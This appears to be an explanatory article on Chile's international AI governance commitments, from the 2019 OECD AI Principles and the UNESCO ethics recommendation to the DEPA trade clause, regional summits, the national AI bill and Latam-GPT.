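# Chile's international commitments on AI governance

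## What Chile accepted with the OECD AI Principles in 2019

Since 2019 Chile has accepted a series of international texts on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), including the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, regional texts such as the Santiago Declaration of 2023, and several United Nations processes. Almost all are soft law, which means states accept them politically but no court can enforce them. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) leads on AI within Chile and has also used these forums to claim a leading role for the country in Latin America.

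Sebastián Piñera, of the centre-right, was president until March 2022, followed by Gabriel Boric, of the left, until March 2026, and then José Antonio Kast, of the right.

Chile's international commitments on AI governance began on 22 May 2019 at the yearly ministerial meeting of the OECD in Paris. Chile is a member of the OECD, through which mostly high-income democracies compare and coordinate economic policy. The ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

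### What adherence means

The OECD's Council, on which every member country sits, adopts Decisions, which legally bind all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes Recommendations as a political commitment and expects the countries that adhere to them to "do their best to implement them".

The adherents are the OECD's members and any other countries that choose to sign up. Each should promote and put into practice five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, and follow five recommendations in its own policies and its dealings with other countries. The wording is loose throughout. For example, governments should "consider" long-term public investment in research and provide ways of sharing AI knowledge "as appropriate". The text sets no dates, budgets or minimum levels of performance. A government that did nothing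 would fall short of what other adherents expect, but it would not break any legal obligation.

On the day the Principles were adopted, the OECD (2019) acknowledged that they were not legally binding and cited the influence of its earlier texts. Its Privacy Guidelines, which set limits on the collection and use of personal data, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The comparison is fair but limited, because the Privacy Guidelines date from 1980 and had almost forty years to influence legislation.

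### The ten principles and their revision

The first five principles concern "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's life, including those that only deploy it. The Council revised all five in 2024.

| Principle | What AI actors should do | What the 2024 revision added |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue benefits for people and the planet, such as lower inequality | An explicit reference to environmental sustainability |
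| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Respect privacy, equality and labour rights, and keep a capacity for human oversight | Disinformation that AI amplifies, and misuse of systems, whether intentional or not |
| Transparency and explainability | Make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and enable those it harms to challenge its output | A clearer account of what to disclose |
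| Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Means to override, repair or retire a harmful system safely |
| Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of systems, trace data and decisions, and manage risk at every stage | Fuller text on tracing and risk management, and cooperation with suppliers and users |

Under the five recommendations for governments, they should invest in AI research and in open tools and datasets, and foster the data, computing and connectivity that developers depend on. To keep regulation flexible, they should define outcomes, adapt existing rules where necessary, and consider letting developers test systems in controlled environments. They should also train people to work with AI and support workers whom it displaces. Finally, they should cooperate with other countries, particularly on technical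 standards and on indicators that allow comparison between countries. None of this requires an AI statute, so Chile could follow the Principles with or without the AI bill that the Boric government introduced.

The Council has amended the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it replaced the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024 it revised the principles and recommendations, largely because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The heading of the second principle, which was "Human-centred values and fairness" in 2019, now refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The revision also added that governments should work towards compatible rules across borders, since so many had begun to write AI policies. It did not change the text's legal status.

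### Who acted for Chile

The Paris meeting was mainly about economics, and Chile sent economic officials. Finance Minister Felipe Larraín and Rodrigo Yáñez, the Foreign Ministry's undersecretary for international economic relations, both attended, according to the quarterly bulletin of Chile's mission to the OECD (Government of Chile, 2019). Neither man appears to have drawn public attention to the AI Principles. In a Finance Ministry press release of 23 May, carried by Mediabanco (2019), Larraín discussed the trade war between the United States and China, digital jobs and the environment, but did not mention the Principles. The mission listed them at the back of its bulletin among new OECD publications, next to a report on electronic commerce.

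MinCiencia was very new. Its undersecretary, Carolina Torrealba, presented the ministry at an OECD meeting on innovation policy in early April. The OECD's digital policy committee had already approved the draft Recommendation in mid-March, so MinCiencia probably had little influence on it.

However, the ministry that would have to apply the Principles took up AI at home at about the time other officials were accepting them in Paris. *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Diario Oficial, 2021), the decree that approved the national AI policy, records that MinCiencia and two other ministries spent the first half of 2019 comparing other countries' AI strategies. They also found more than 30 AI projects under way or in preparation in Chile's public services. MinCiencia took the results to Piñera, who commissioned it to write a national policy.

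That split between content and diplomacy has lasted. MinCiencia's founding law, Law 21.105, charges it with advising the president on science and technology policy and coordinating that policy. Chile's entry in the OECD's policy database lists the ministry as responsible for writing and carrying out the national AI strategy. The Foreign Ministry runs the mission in Paris and handles digital trade agreements through its trade undersecretariat. Its ministers also appear at AI events. Alberto van Klaveren, Boric's foreign minister, opened a regional AI meeting co-organised by UNESCO, according to La Región Hoy. The Finance Ministry is also involved, since its minister tends to lead Chile's delegation at OECD ministerials. Mario Marcel did so in May 2024, with trade undersecretary Claudia Sanhueza, at the meeting that revised the Principles (Ministry of Finance of Chile, 2024).

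The 2024 update of Chile's national AI policy made international coordination a separate heading for the first time (Government of Chile, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024). Under that heading, the government undertook to promote Chile's participation in international forums and in the debate on standards, but did not assign the work to a particular ministry.

### "One of the first countries"

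The decree that approved the 2024 update of Chile's national AI policy claims that, by adhering to the OECD's recommendations in 2019, Chile became "uno de los primeros países" (one of the first countries) to adopt this international standard. The government signed the decree on 11 April 2024, and it appeared in the official gazette on 28 January 2025 as Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).

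Chile was among the first countries to adopt the OECD AI Principles, but so was nearly every other country that had adopted them by December 2023. All 36 countries that were then OECD members adopted them on the same day in 2019, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Seven of these 42 countries were in Latin America, including Chile and Mexico, the region's only OECD members at the time. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine adopted the Principles later, bringing the total to 46 by December 2023.

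The non-members arguably did more, because they did not have to take part. Colombia, not yet a member, announced its adherence as a national decision. Its delegation included the deputy minister for the digital economy, according to an official statement in Ámbito Jurídico's *Colombia se adhiere a acuerdo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2019).

The government's claim seems to have grown between the 2021 and 2024 versions of the policy. In 2021 it wrote that Chile had adhered to "el primer estándar a nivel internacional", the first international standard on the subject, which matches the OECD's own description. In 2024 it applied the word "first" to Chile instead of the standard. In both versions it also attributed the text to an OECD "Consejo de IA", or AI Council. The text was in fact adopted by the OECD Council, the organisation's general governing body, and "on Artificial Intelligence"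 in the title describes the Recommendation.

### Reporting without sanctions

The OECD follows up on the Recommendation through reporting. Twice a year it invites a national contact point in each participating country to describe the country's AI policies in a structured survey, including details such as budgets and target groups. The OECD publishes the answers in a database on the OECD.AI website. Its digital policy committee also has to report to the Council on how countries apply the Recommendation. The first such report came in April 2024, and the next is due by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision. The procedure includes no penalties and no formal findings that a particular country has fallen short.

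In that first report, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It counted 850 policy initiatives from them and the European Union, and 41 national AI strategies, and took the volume as a sign of commitment. This is weak evidence, because a count of initiatives measures how much governments report, and most of them would presumably have written an AI strategy in these years even without the Principles. Governments that borrowed from the text provide better evidence. The report's summary gives several examples, including Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye, which used the Principles as a foundation for their national strategies. Chile is not among the examples, although its 2021 policy sets out all ten principles.

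Chile's own entry shows how little the system checks what it receives. The national contact point added *AI National Policy* (2025) to the database in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. Yet the description still says that MinCiencia "is leading a working plan" to launch a policy in early 2021, more than four years before the entry was added, and it doesn't mention the 2024 update. According to the entry, Chile has a mechanism to monitor the policy, but nobody has evaluated the results. A reader in another government would learn that Chile has a strategy and which ministry is in charge, but little about what has happened since.

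### One definition, from Paris to Santiago

The effect of the Principles in Chile is easiest to trace in the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. Chile's 2021 policy quoted it in Spanish as the second of two definitions. The first, from the University of Montreal, described AI as a set of computing techniques for tasks that usually require intelligence.

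The 2019 wording fitted generative systems badly, since a chatbot's essay is hardly a prediction or a decision in the ordinary sense, and users do not state every objective. Under the November 2023 definition, an AI system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision also added "content" to the list of possible outputs, changed the environments a system can influence from "real or virtual" to "physical or virtual", and added a clause on how some systems continue to adapt after deployment.

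Chile's decree included all of these changes five months later. The 2024 policy drops the Montreal definition and states that it adheres to the OECD's, which it gives in a close Spanish translation, citing the OECD as the source. In this case, the Chilean text clearly comes from the international one. The definition has modest practical effect because it applies "para efectos de esta política" (for the purposes of this policy), so it creates no duties for companies.

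The rest of the policy has mixed origins. The 2024 text has seven guidelines for the ethical use of AI, from human control to accountability. They overlap with the OECD's principles, but their headings are closer to the seven requirements that a European Commission expert group published in April 2019.

### The AI article in a trade treaty

Chile has also accepted a clause on AI in a binding treaty, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which covers digital trade. Chile opened negotiations with New Zealand and Singapore in Viña del Mar in May 2019, the month of the Paris meeting, and the three governments signed the agreement in June 2020. Unlike an OECD Recommendation, the agreement had to go through the Chilean Congress, which completed its work on 3 August 2021. It entered into force for Chile on 23 November 2021, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Economy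 Association Agreement (DEPA) enters into force in Chile* (2021). South Korea joined in May 2024.

Article 8.2 of the treaty deals with AI (*Text of the DEPA*, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry). Its first two paragraphs only "recognise" that AI is spreading and that ethical frameworks matter. The third says the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible use. The fourth says they shall endeavour to take account of internationally recognised principles, "including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values". Those four terms appear in the headings of the OECD's 2019 principles. The treaty therefore legally binds the parties to try to take account of principles like the OECD's, but not to adopt them.

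DEPA's procedures are firmer than its AI clause. Each party must report on its progress in implementing the agreement whenever the joint committee of the parties meets, whereas the OECD only invites its contact points to report. DEPA also provides for arbitration. An annex exempts four articles, including those on cross-border data flows and the location of servers, which are worded much more strictly ("Each Party shall allow"). The AI article is not exempt, so New Zealand, for instance, could in principle bring a case against Chile over it. New Zealand would have to show that Chile had not even tried, and Chile could cite its National AI Policy in response.

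## UNESCO's ethics recommendation and its effect on Chilean policy

In November 2021 Chile and the other 192 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (the UNESCO Recommendation). A month later the Piñera government issued the decree approving Chile's first National AI Policy. The UNESCO Recommendation probably came too late to shape that policy, so its influence is more likely to appear in the revision under Boric.

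### What the UNESCO text adds

The UNESCO Recommendation, like the OECD AI Principles, is soft law, and both cover transparency, safety, accountability and human oversight. UNESCO's text is much longer and sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas.

The UNESCO recommendation's largest addition to the OECD text is ethical impact assessment. Under the recommendation, governments should set up frameworks for predicting how an AI system may affect human rights, vulnerable groups, work and the environment, and for monitoring it afterwards. They should also write a procedure for these assessments into regulation, particularly for public authorities. Under the principle of proportionality, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. The same principle rules out mass surveillance and social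 scoring (rating people on their behaviour or characteristics), whereas the OECD text lists no unacceptable uses.

The OECD mentions environmental sustainability only briefly. Under the UNESCO Recommendation, states and companies should assess AI systems' energy use, carbon footprint and raw materials, and prefer methods that need less data and power. National digital policies should include a publicly funded gender action plan. States should also use AI to help preserve cultural heritage and indigenous languages.

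UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on how they have acted on its recommendations, and reports on the ethics recommendation are due every four years. This duty is firmer than the OECD's invitation to national contact points because the constitution is a treaty. However, states face no penalty for failing to report, and each describes its own record.

States should also evaluate their own AI policies. To help them, UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a voluntary study of how prepared a state is to apply the Recommendation. Chile invited UNESCO to help with one while MinCiencia was revising the National AI Policy.

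### How the readiness assessment worked

UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) presents the results. The assessment began with a review of the country's laws, institutions and infrastructure, followed by a public consultation and recommendations. Foresight Consultancy ran the process and drafted the report. MinCiencia coordinated the regional workshops and gathered information, and other ministries supplied more. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave financial support.

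In June and July 2023 more than 200 people took part in sessions in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online. They discussed six themes that MinCiencia and UNESCO had chosen, including work, democracy, regulation and the environment.

The diagnosis covered five dimensions.

| Dimension | What UNESCO found in place | What it found weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | An AI policy with 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives; ethics guides for public data projects | A data protection law from 1999, with only 4 of 60 proposed amendments approved; no duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
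| Social and cultural | Almost equal internet use by women and men | Attainment in science and engineering of 6.76% for women and 38.61% for men; no specific policy on AI's environmental impact or on its use for heritage and indigenous languages |
| Scientific and educational | Ten master's programmes and one doctoral programme in AI and data science | Research spending of 0.34% of GDP in 2020, among the lowest in the OECD; only six AI patents first filed in Chile |
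| Economic | AI hiring in December 2022 that was 5% above its 2016 level | No data on the share of job advertisements that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | 4G or 5G coverage of 97% | Limited computing power; 15 data centres, 11 of them in Santiago |

Some of the figures are uncertain. UNESCO gives two totals for Chilean publications on AI from 2012 to 2023: 4,103 from CENIA, the national AI research centre, and 13,627 from the OECD. Both bodies drew on the same database but used different rules for what counts as an AI publication. The legal findings are easier to check and matter more for policy. In 2023, Chile had no law on government purchases of AI systems, and none that set up oversight or compensation for the harm such systems cause.

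Experts also named nine obstacles to making AI policy in Chile. They included slow lawmaking, tight budgets, poor coordination between ministries and the four-year presidential term, which makes it hard to sustain a policy from one government to the next.

UNESCO grouped its recommendations under regulation, institutions and skills. On regulation, Chile should:

- give urgency to the data protection and cybersecurity bills then in Congress
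- create adaptive governance for AI regulation, with a role for groups outside government
- explore sandboxes, in which developers test systems under supervision
- promote ethical principles through public purchasing
- use guidelines and other soft rules to spread those principles

The recommendations on institutions were that Chile update its National AI Policy and action plan, evaluate them early, collect better data on AI use and help local governments write their own strategies. The recommendations on skills included retraining workers, creating a working group on AI and culture, and taking a larger part in international standard-setting.

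### First in the world or first in Latin America

Chile's Foreign Ministry describes Chile as the first country to complete the readiness assessment. At the launch of the updated policy in May 2024, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, made the narrower claim that Chile was the first Latin American member state to complete it and turn it into concrete action. Marca Chile, the country's promotion agency, reported her remarks in *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024). MinCiencia also made the regional claim in *Traspaso de Gobierno*, its handover report to the next government.

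In the foreword to the 2023 report, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, called Chile "the very first country to complete the RAM and the country report", referring to UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. UNESCO's summary describes Chile as "one of the first" to implement the method. Both are true, since several countries were carrying out assessments at the same time and Chile finished before the others. UNESCO runs the programme, so it is well placed to know the order. Finishing first is evidence of speed and willingness, but Chile could have done so with poor results.

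### The ministry's part in its own assessment

MinCiencia leads on Chile's AI policy and also helped to assess it, which is an obvious objection to the assessment. It invited UNESCO, coordinated the workshops, supplied information and helped to choose the themes. UNESCO called the ministry's cooperation "indispensable" and thanked the minister, Aisén Etcheverry, and her undersecretary, Carolina Gaínza.

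UNESCO lists José Antonio Guridi as a member of the report's drafting team. The draft of Chile's first National AI Policy, which the Piñera government put out for consultation, lists José A. Guridi as coordinator. These are probably the same person, and if so, one of the report's drafters was assessing a policy he had coordinated.

Some government participation is unavoidable, because only the ministries know which rules they are preparing and how they apply existing ones. Many of the figures also came from outside bodies such as the OECD and the World Bank, and the report includes many findings unfavorable to the government. UNESCO noted repeatedly that nobody had evaluated whether particular policies worked, including the policy on gender equality in science and the plan to close the digital divide. It also cited an evaluation by Chile's budget office that found no evidence that giving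 pupils laptops improved their results or attendance.

However, criticism of missing rules suited MinCiencia, which was already updating the policy and would soon send Congress an AI bill. The list of gaps is still credible, since readers can check most of it against Chilean law. The objection applies more strongly to the praise, such as UNESCO's description of Chile's strategy as a "global reference".

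### From the findings to the 2024 policy

UNESCO expected the updated policy by the end of 2023. Etcheverry presented it in May 2024, after an online consultation that drew about 600 responses. Between 78.3% and 91.7% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with each proposal.

The update added five strands: international coordination, the environment and climate crisis, inclusion and non-discrimination, children and adolescents, and culture and heritage. Most correspond to gaps identified in the readiness assessment, culture most clearly. UNESCO had found no policy on AI and heritage and recommended a working group, and the new action plan includes an assessment of AI's impact on culture, the creative industries and heritage. Experts in the readiness assessment had also complained that nobody was analysing the ethics of technologies used on children and other vulnerable groups.

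UNESCO's recommendation matches the 2024 strand less closely on international coordination. UNESCO had found that Chile barely took part in standard-setting, with its statistics institute participating in one subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization, and recommended that it do more. The 2024 strand covers much more than standard-setting.

The Ministerio de Ciencia says the assessment's results directly guided the new action plan. This is plausible for the plan's content, but the decision to update the policy came before the assessment. Interest in AI ethics in Chile also predates the UNESCO Recommendation. In 2019, the national innovation council named an "ethical-regulatory framework" as one of five areas for action on AI, according to the decree in the Diario Oficial (2025).

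The new data protection law is also weak evidence of UNESCO's influence. UNESCO made the law a priority in 2023, when the bill was already in its final stages in Congress, and Chile enacted it in 2024.

### What became of the action plan

The 2024 action plan contains 177 measures for 14 ministries, with a progress check twice a year. One hundred had a 2026 deadline, and Marca Chile reported that the ministries had committed to completing these under Boric, who left office in March of that year. For example, MinCiencia was to fund research on using AI to save energy, and the Health Ministry was to set ethical standards for publishing health data.

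It is unclear how many of the hundred the government completed. The handover report's chapter on the policy describes selected achievements but gives no total. In 2024, MinCiencia issued a circular with the first common guidelines for AI in public services, covering matters such as transparency, data protection and discrimination. It also built a network of AI contacts in 18 ministries and services, which reported regularly on their measures. A council of ministers for AI met for the first time in 2025, and a programme helped municipalities use AI responsibly.

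These are real changes in how the state handles AI. The circular also provides practical rules for the public sector, which both UNESCO and the ministry had identified as a need. But the government set a measurable target and a system to track it, then left office without stating the result in its main account of the policy. MinCiencia advised its successors to start a new cycle of the plan for 2026–2028, with better measures of progress.

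### The AI bill as a test

The AI bill tests how far soft law constrains a government that did not negotiate it. Boric's government introduced the bill in May 2024 and merged it with a motion that members of Congress had presented a year earlier. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), lists European rules and principles agreed under UNESCO and the OECD among its sources. The Chamber of Deputies approved the bill's general idea by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions, and voted down some of its provisions before sending it to the Senate.

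The bill places AI systems in four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. The greater the possible harm, the more duties a system's developers and users have. The bill bans social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). Systems for education, employment, health and public order face strict limits. Fines can reach 20,000 monthly tax units, or about US$1.4 million in December 2026.

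Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out to replace this model. In August 2026 she called the bill "incongruente" (incongruous) and objected that it followed European legislation built around preventing risks and prohibiting uses. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that she preferred the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which she saw as better for investment and innovation. By October she was preparing an amendment without risk categories. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she argued that Chile should enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, because a country that only observes is "a passenger". She also called the choice between innovation and safety false.

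### Whether the international texts require risk categories

Neither UNESCO's recommendation nor the OECD AI Principles ask governments to sort AI systems into risk classes. The OECD principles do call for risk management, but their advice on flexible regulation gives Lincolao some support.

The UNESCO Recommendation comes closer to a system of risk levels. It encourages states to consider certifying AI systems, with levels of audit that could vary with the sensitivity of the field and the expected impact, without placing an excessive burden on small firms and start-ups. This graduated approach is optional and much looser than four risk levels set by statute. The headings of UNESCO's 2023 regulatory advice to Chile do not include a call for risk levels.

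The Ministerio de Ciencia overstated the connection when it described the risk classification in Chile's AI bill as consistent with UNESCO's recommendation, because the four risk levels come from the European Union's AI Act. The bill's ethical principles and transparency duties are consistent with the recommendation, and its ban on social scoring follows the UNESCO text closely.

Boric's officials also favoured the risk levels because they wanted strict rules only where the danger justified them. They thought the earlier motion in Congress was too restrictive and feared high compliance costs for small Chilean firms. They argued that clear rules would give investors certainty and that matching foreign requirements would make Chilean AI products easier to export. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), the Catholic University's public policy centre (Centro de Políticas Públicas UC) likewise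 wanted Chilean rules to work alongside those of other countries. Compatibility is not a decisive reason for the levels, though, because Chile also trades with countries that have no law like the European one.

Removing the categories would not in itself breach either commitment. Whether the replacement provides for impact assessment, limits on unacceptable uses and redress matters more. Experts raised a related concern in September, saying that the challenge was to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*).

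Lincolao's draft also met technical, legal and fiscal objections within the government, from the Finance Ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute concerned a tax break that would have let technology firms write off 100% of an investment through accelerated depreciation. In November the Senate's science committee stopped waiting for the amendment and unanimously approved the general idea of the existing bill, with a provisional deadline of 4 December for changes.

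The government filed its replacement text on that day. According to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, it proposes a framework law under which people can develop and use AI without prior authorisation, with a strong focus on the state's own role. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate. The text leaves sanctions to general and sector-specific laws, so it presumably still drops risk categories, as planned in October.

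The new text leaves sanctions to other laws, and this is the part most open to criticism based on UNESCO's findings. In 2023 UNESCO found that no Chilean law provided for oversight or compensation when an AI system causes harm. The data protection law has since filled part of that gap, but it covers only harm that involves personal data, and an AI system can injure or mislead people in other ways. The Senate has not yet voted on the new text. If senators adopt it, the bill must return to the Chamber of Deputies, which approved the earlier version with risk levels.

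## How the Science Ministry sought a leading role in Latin America

In 2023, while UNESCO was assessing Chile's readiness for AI, MinCiencia was preparing a regional summit on AI. It organised the summit with UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and brought ministers and senior officials to Santiago on 23 and 24 October. The region had no permanent forum on the ethics of AI, and the ministry wanted to create one and lead it.

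### The case for a common voice

At the opening, science minister Aisén Etcheverry said the main aim was a body that would give the region "una voz común" (a common voice) on AI. The OECD and the UN were already debating the technology, and she thought Latin America had a lot to contribute. She wanted governments to agree on how to represent the region in those debates, "ojalá desde Chile" (ideally from Chile), La Región Hoy reported. Foreign minister Alberto van Klaveren also argued for more representation and said the region should have sovereignty over its technological capabilities.

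Small countries have little influence over international standards on their own, so the argument for negotiating together is sound. But it depends on the governments wanting roughly the same things. The delegations in Santiago came from countries with very different political systems and very unequal technology sectors, including Brazil, Venezuela and Saint Lucia.

Accounts of the turnout vary. La Región Hoy named 18 countries at the opening, while MinCiencia's handover report says authorities from 24 took part. The number of states that agreed to the final declaration is usually given as 20, but the declaration has no list of signatories.

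### What the Santiago Declaration asks

In the summit's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the governments complained that developing countries have been absent or poorly represented in the forums where states coordinate and govern technology. A footnote cites the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation for this point, so the complaint was already familiar at the UN. The governments also wanted Latin Americans to take part in research and development, and not only supply raw data or do manual labelling that adds little value.

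The governments agreed to begin analysing whether they need new legal frameworks for AI. The analysis should balance preventive regulation with support for innovation. A government could keep this commitment by studying the question, without passing any law. Boric's AI bill is consistent with the declaration, and so is the lighter text that Kast's government wants to replace it with.

The institutional decisions were more definite. The governments approved a Regional Working Group with a view to creating an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean. They elected Chile to head the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each government undertook to name a contact person, and they agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years. The declaration does not set a date for the council or describe its powers.

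### Three more summits

| Summit | Countries | Main results | Lead country of the Regional Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20, by the usual count | Regional Working Group; plan for an intergovernmental council | Chile |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 | Promise to seek coordinated positions in international forums | Chile |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | 20 | First roadmap, for 2024–2025; permanent working group; annual summits | Uruguay, taking over from Chile |
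| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | More than 20 | Second roadmap, for 2026–2027; specialist group on disinformation | Unclear |

Colombia called the Cartagena meeting separately from the Santiago series. The 17 countries named in the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), including Chile, credited the Santiago summit with starting the regional process. The UN was about to adopt its Global Digital Compact, and the countries wanted any international framework for AI to reflect the region's circumstances, including its gaps in data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. They created no new body. The result was mixed for Chile, because its neighbours acknowledged its role at a summit that Colombia had convened on much the same subject less than a year after Santiago's.

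Governments meeting in Montevideo produced the first roadmap, which the national contacts had helped to prepare. It covers governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, the protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), the governments made the working group permanent, with UNESCO and CAF as its technical secretariat, and told it to write its own terms of reference. The preamble stresses each country's right to set its own policies, so the roadmap is non-binding guidance.

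The same declaration thanks Chile for leading the group and hands the work to Uruguay, so Chile had led it for about a year. The 20 participating countries unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the next summit, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024).

That summit was due in October 2025, but the organising committee postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to secure attendance at the highest political level. It took place on 25 and 26 June, 20 months after the previous one, although the governments had agreed in Montevideo to meet every year.

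The OECD's summary, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), describes the second roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. The roadmap keeps the five areas of the first and gives countries 12 months to act. Its planned outputs are more concrete than those in the earlier declarations, and include a regional group of specialists on disinformation, a rapid-response manual, an open course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The governments also declared the working group permanent and the summits annual, as they had done in Montevideo. Repeating those decisions after a year without a summit suggests that the arrangements were still fragile, though the governments may simply have been reaffirming them.

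Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor in Uruguay who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but noted that the agreement did not include the word "sovereignty". The word had been prominent in van Klaveren's 2023 speech and in the Montevideo text. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, said the test was how many countries turned the commitments into policy, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026).

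It is unclear whether Chile signed in Santo Domingo. The OECD's summary does not list the signatories, and SciDev.Net's report on the summit does not mention Chile.

The intergovernmental council seems never to have been created. Neither the Montevideo Declaration nor MinCiencia's handover report mentions it. In the OECD's account of Santo Domingo, the working group does the coordinating, and the handover report recommends consolidating that group as the permanent regional body. The ministry says the group became a relevant actor in international debates, but it doesn't identify a debate in which the group presented an agreed position. The region gained a forum, but there is little sign so far of the common voice that Etcheverry wanted.

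### First place in the regional index

Chile has also based its claim to leadership on the Latin American AI Index, which it topped in 2026 for the fourth year running. It scored 71.4 points, ahead of Brazil (68.4) and Uruguay (67), according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026). Colombia came next with 56.8.

The index combines measures of three areas. The first is the conditions for using AI, such as connectivity, computing power, data and trained people. The second is research, development and adoption, and the third is governance, including national strategies and regulation.

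CENIA, Chile's national AI research centre, produces the index with the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (CEPAL). MinCiencia describes its relationship with CENIA as a strategic alliance, and says the centre helped to design policy instruments and supported the UNESCO readiness assessment. When the ministry cites the index, it is therefore relying on a partner that is hardly neutral, because CENIA helped with the work being assessed.

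CEPAL's involvement makes crude favouritism less likely, and the scores are plausible. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are more than ten points ahead of the rest, so a moderate change in the method would probably leave Chile in the leading group. Its three-point lead over Brazil is much less secure, because different indicators or weights could reverse it. MinCiencia itself places Chile at the front of the region "junto con Brasil" (together with Brazil) in one passage of its handover report.

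A high score also does not show regional leadership, because a country can have good connectivity, a national strategy and many researchers without influencing its neighbours. MinCiencia said the rankings available in 2022 could not show how ready Chile's public bodies were. It wanted evidence that would separate "percepciones de liderazgo" (perceptions of leadership) from actual capacity.

*Hacia una mirada de la (in)madurez de la inteligencia artificial*, by Molina-Bailon and Mazziero, raises a broader objection to the 2025 edition, questioning what "maturity" in AI can mean when the region consumes far more of the technology than it can design, train and govern. This objection applies to Chile as well as to the countries ranked below it.

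Other governments' decisions are better evidence of Chile's influence. The governments that met in Santiago elected Chile to lead the working group, and ten months later 16 governments besides Chile's credited the Santiago process. That credit is weak evidence because diplomatic texts usually thank hosts generously, but the election gave Chile a real task. Chile's lead was strongest in 2023 and 2024, when it was convening governments, which is unrelated to the index.

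### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, was the most practical part of Chile's regional policy. CENIA proposed it in 2023 and MinCiencia adopted it, partly because most large models are trained mainly on English text and handle the region's dialects, laws and institutions poorly. In April 2025 the ministry, CENIA and CAF signed an agreement for CAF to provide US$250,000.

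According to MinCiencia, more than 50 institutions in 15 countries worked on the project. The ministry signed memoranda with the governments of Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Peru, Costa Rica and Panama, and a letter of intent with Mexico. It scheduled the official launch in Santiago for 10 February 2026, a month before Boric left office.

The ministry presented the model as a step towards technological sovereignty. However, CENIA built it on Llama 3.3, a model from the American company Meta, and did the initial training on Amazon's cloud while Chilean computing centres were still being set up. English accounted for 28.5% of the computing used to process the text, compared with 22.1% for Portuguese, and material on indigenous peoples remained scarce. Building on an open model was sensible given the budget, but it only partly reduces the region's dependence on foreign companies, mainly by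 giving local institutions experience, data and some control over how the model behaves.

Latam-GPT has many contributors from across the region, but Chile will direct it until an inter-regional committee is formed to share control. MinCiencia recommended forming this committee once at least four countries had signed, and left that work to the next government.

### A different message under Lincolao

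Etcheverry spoke of representing Latin America in debates on how to govern AI. Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, also wants Chile to be first in the region, but she speaks of growth, investment and access to the most advanced models, and has looked to the United States for them. She visited Washington in September 2026, and on 16 November she signed a memorandum in San Francisco with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

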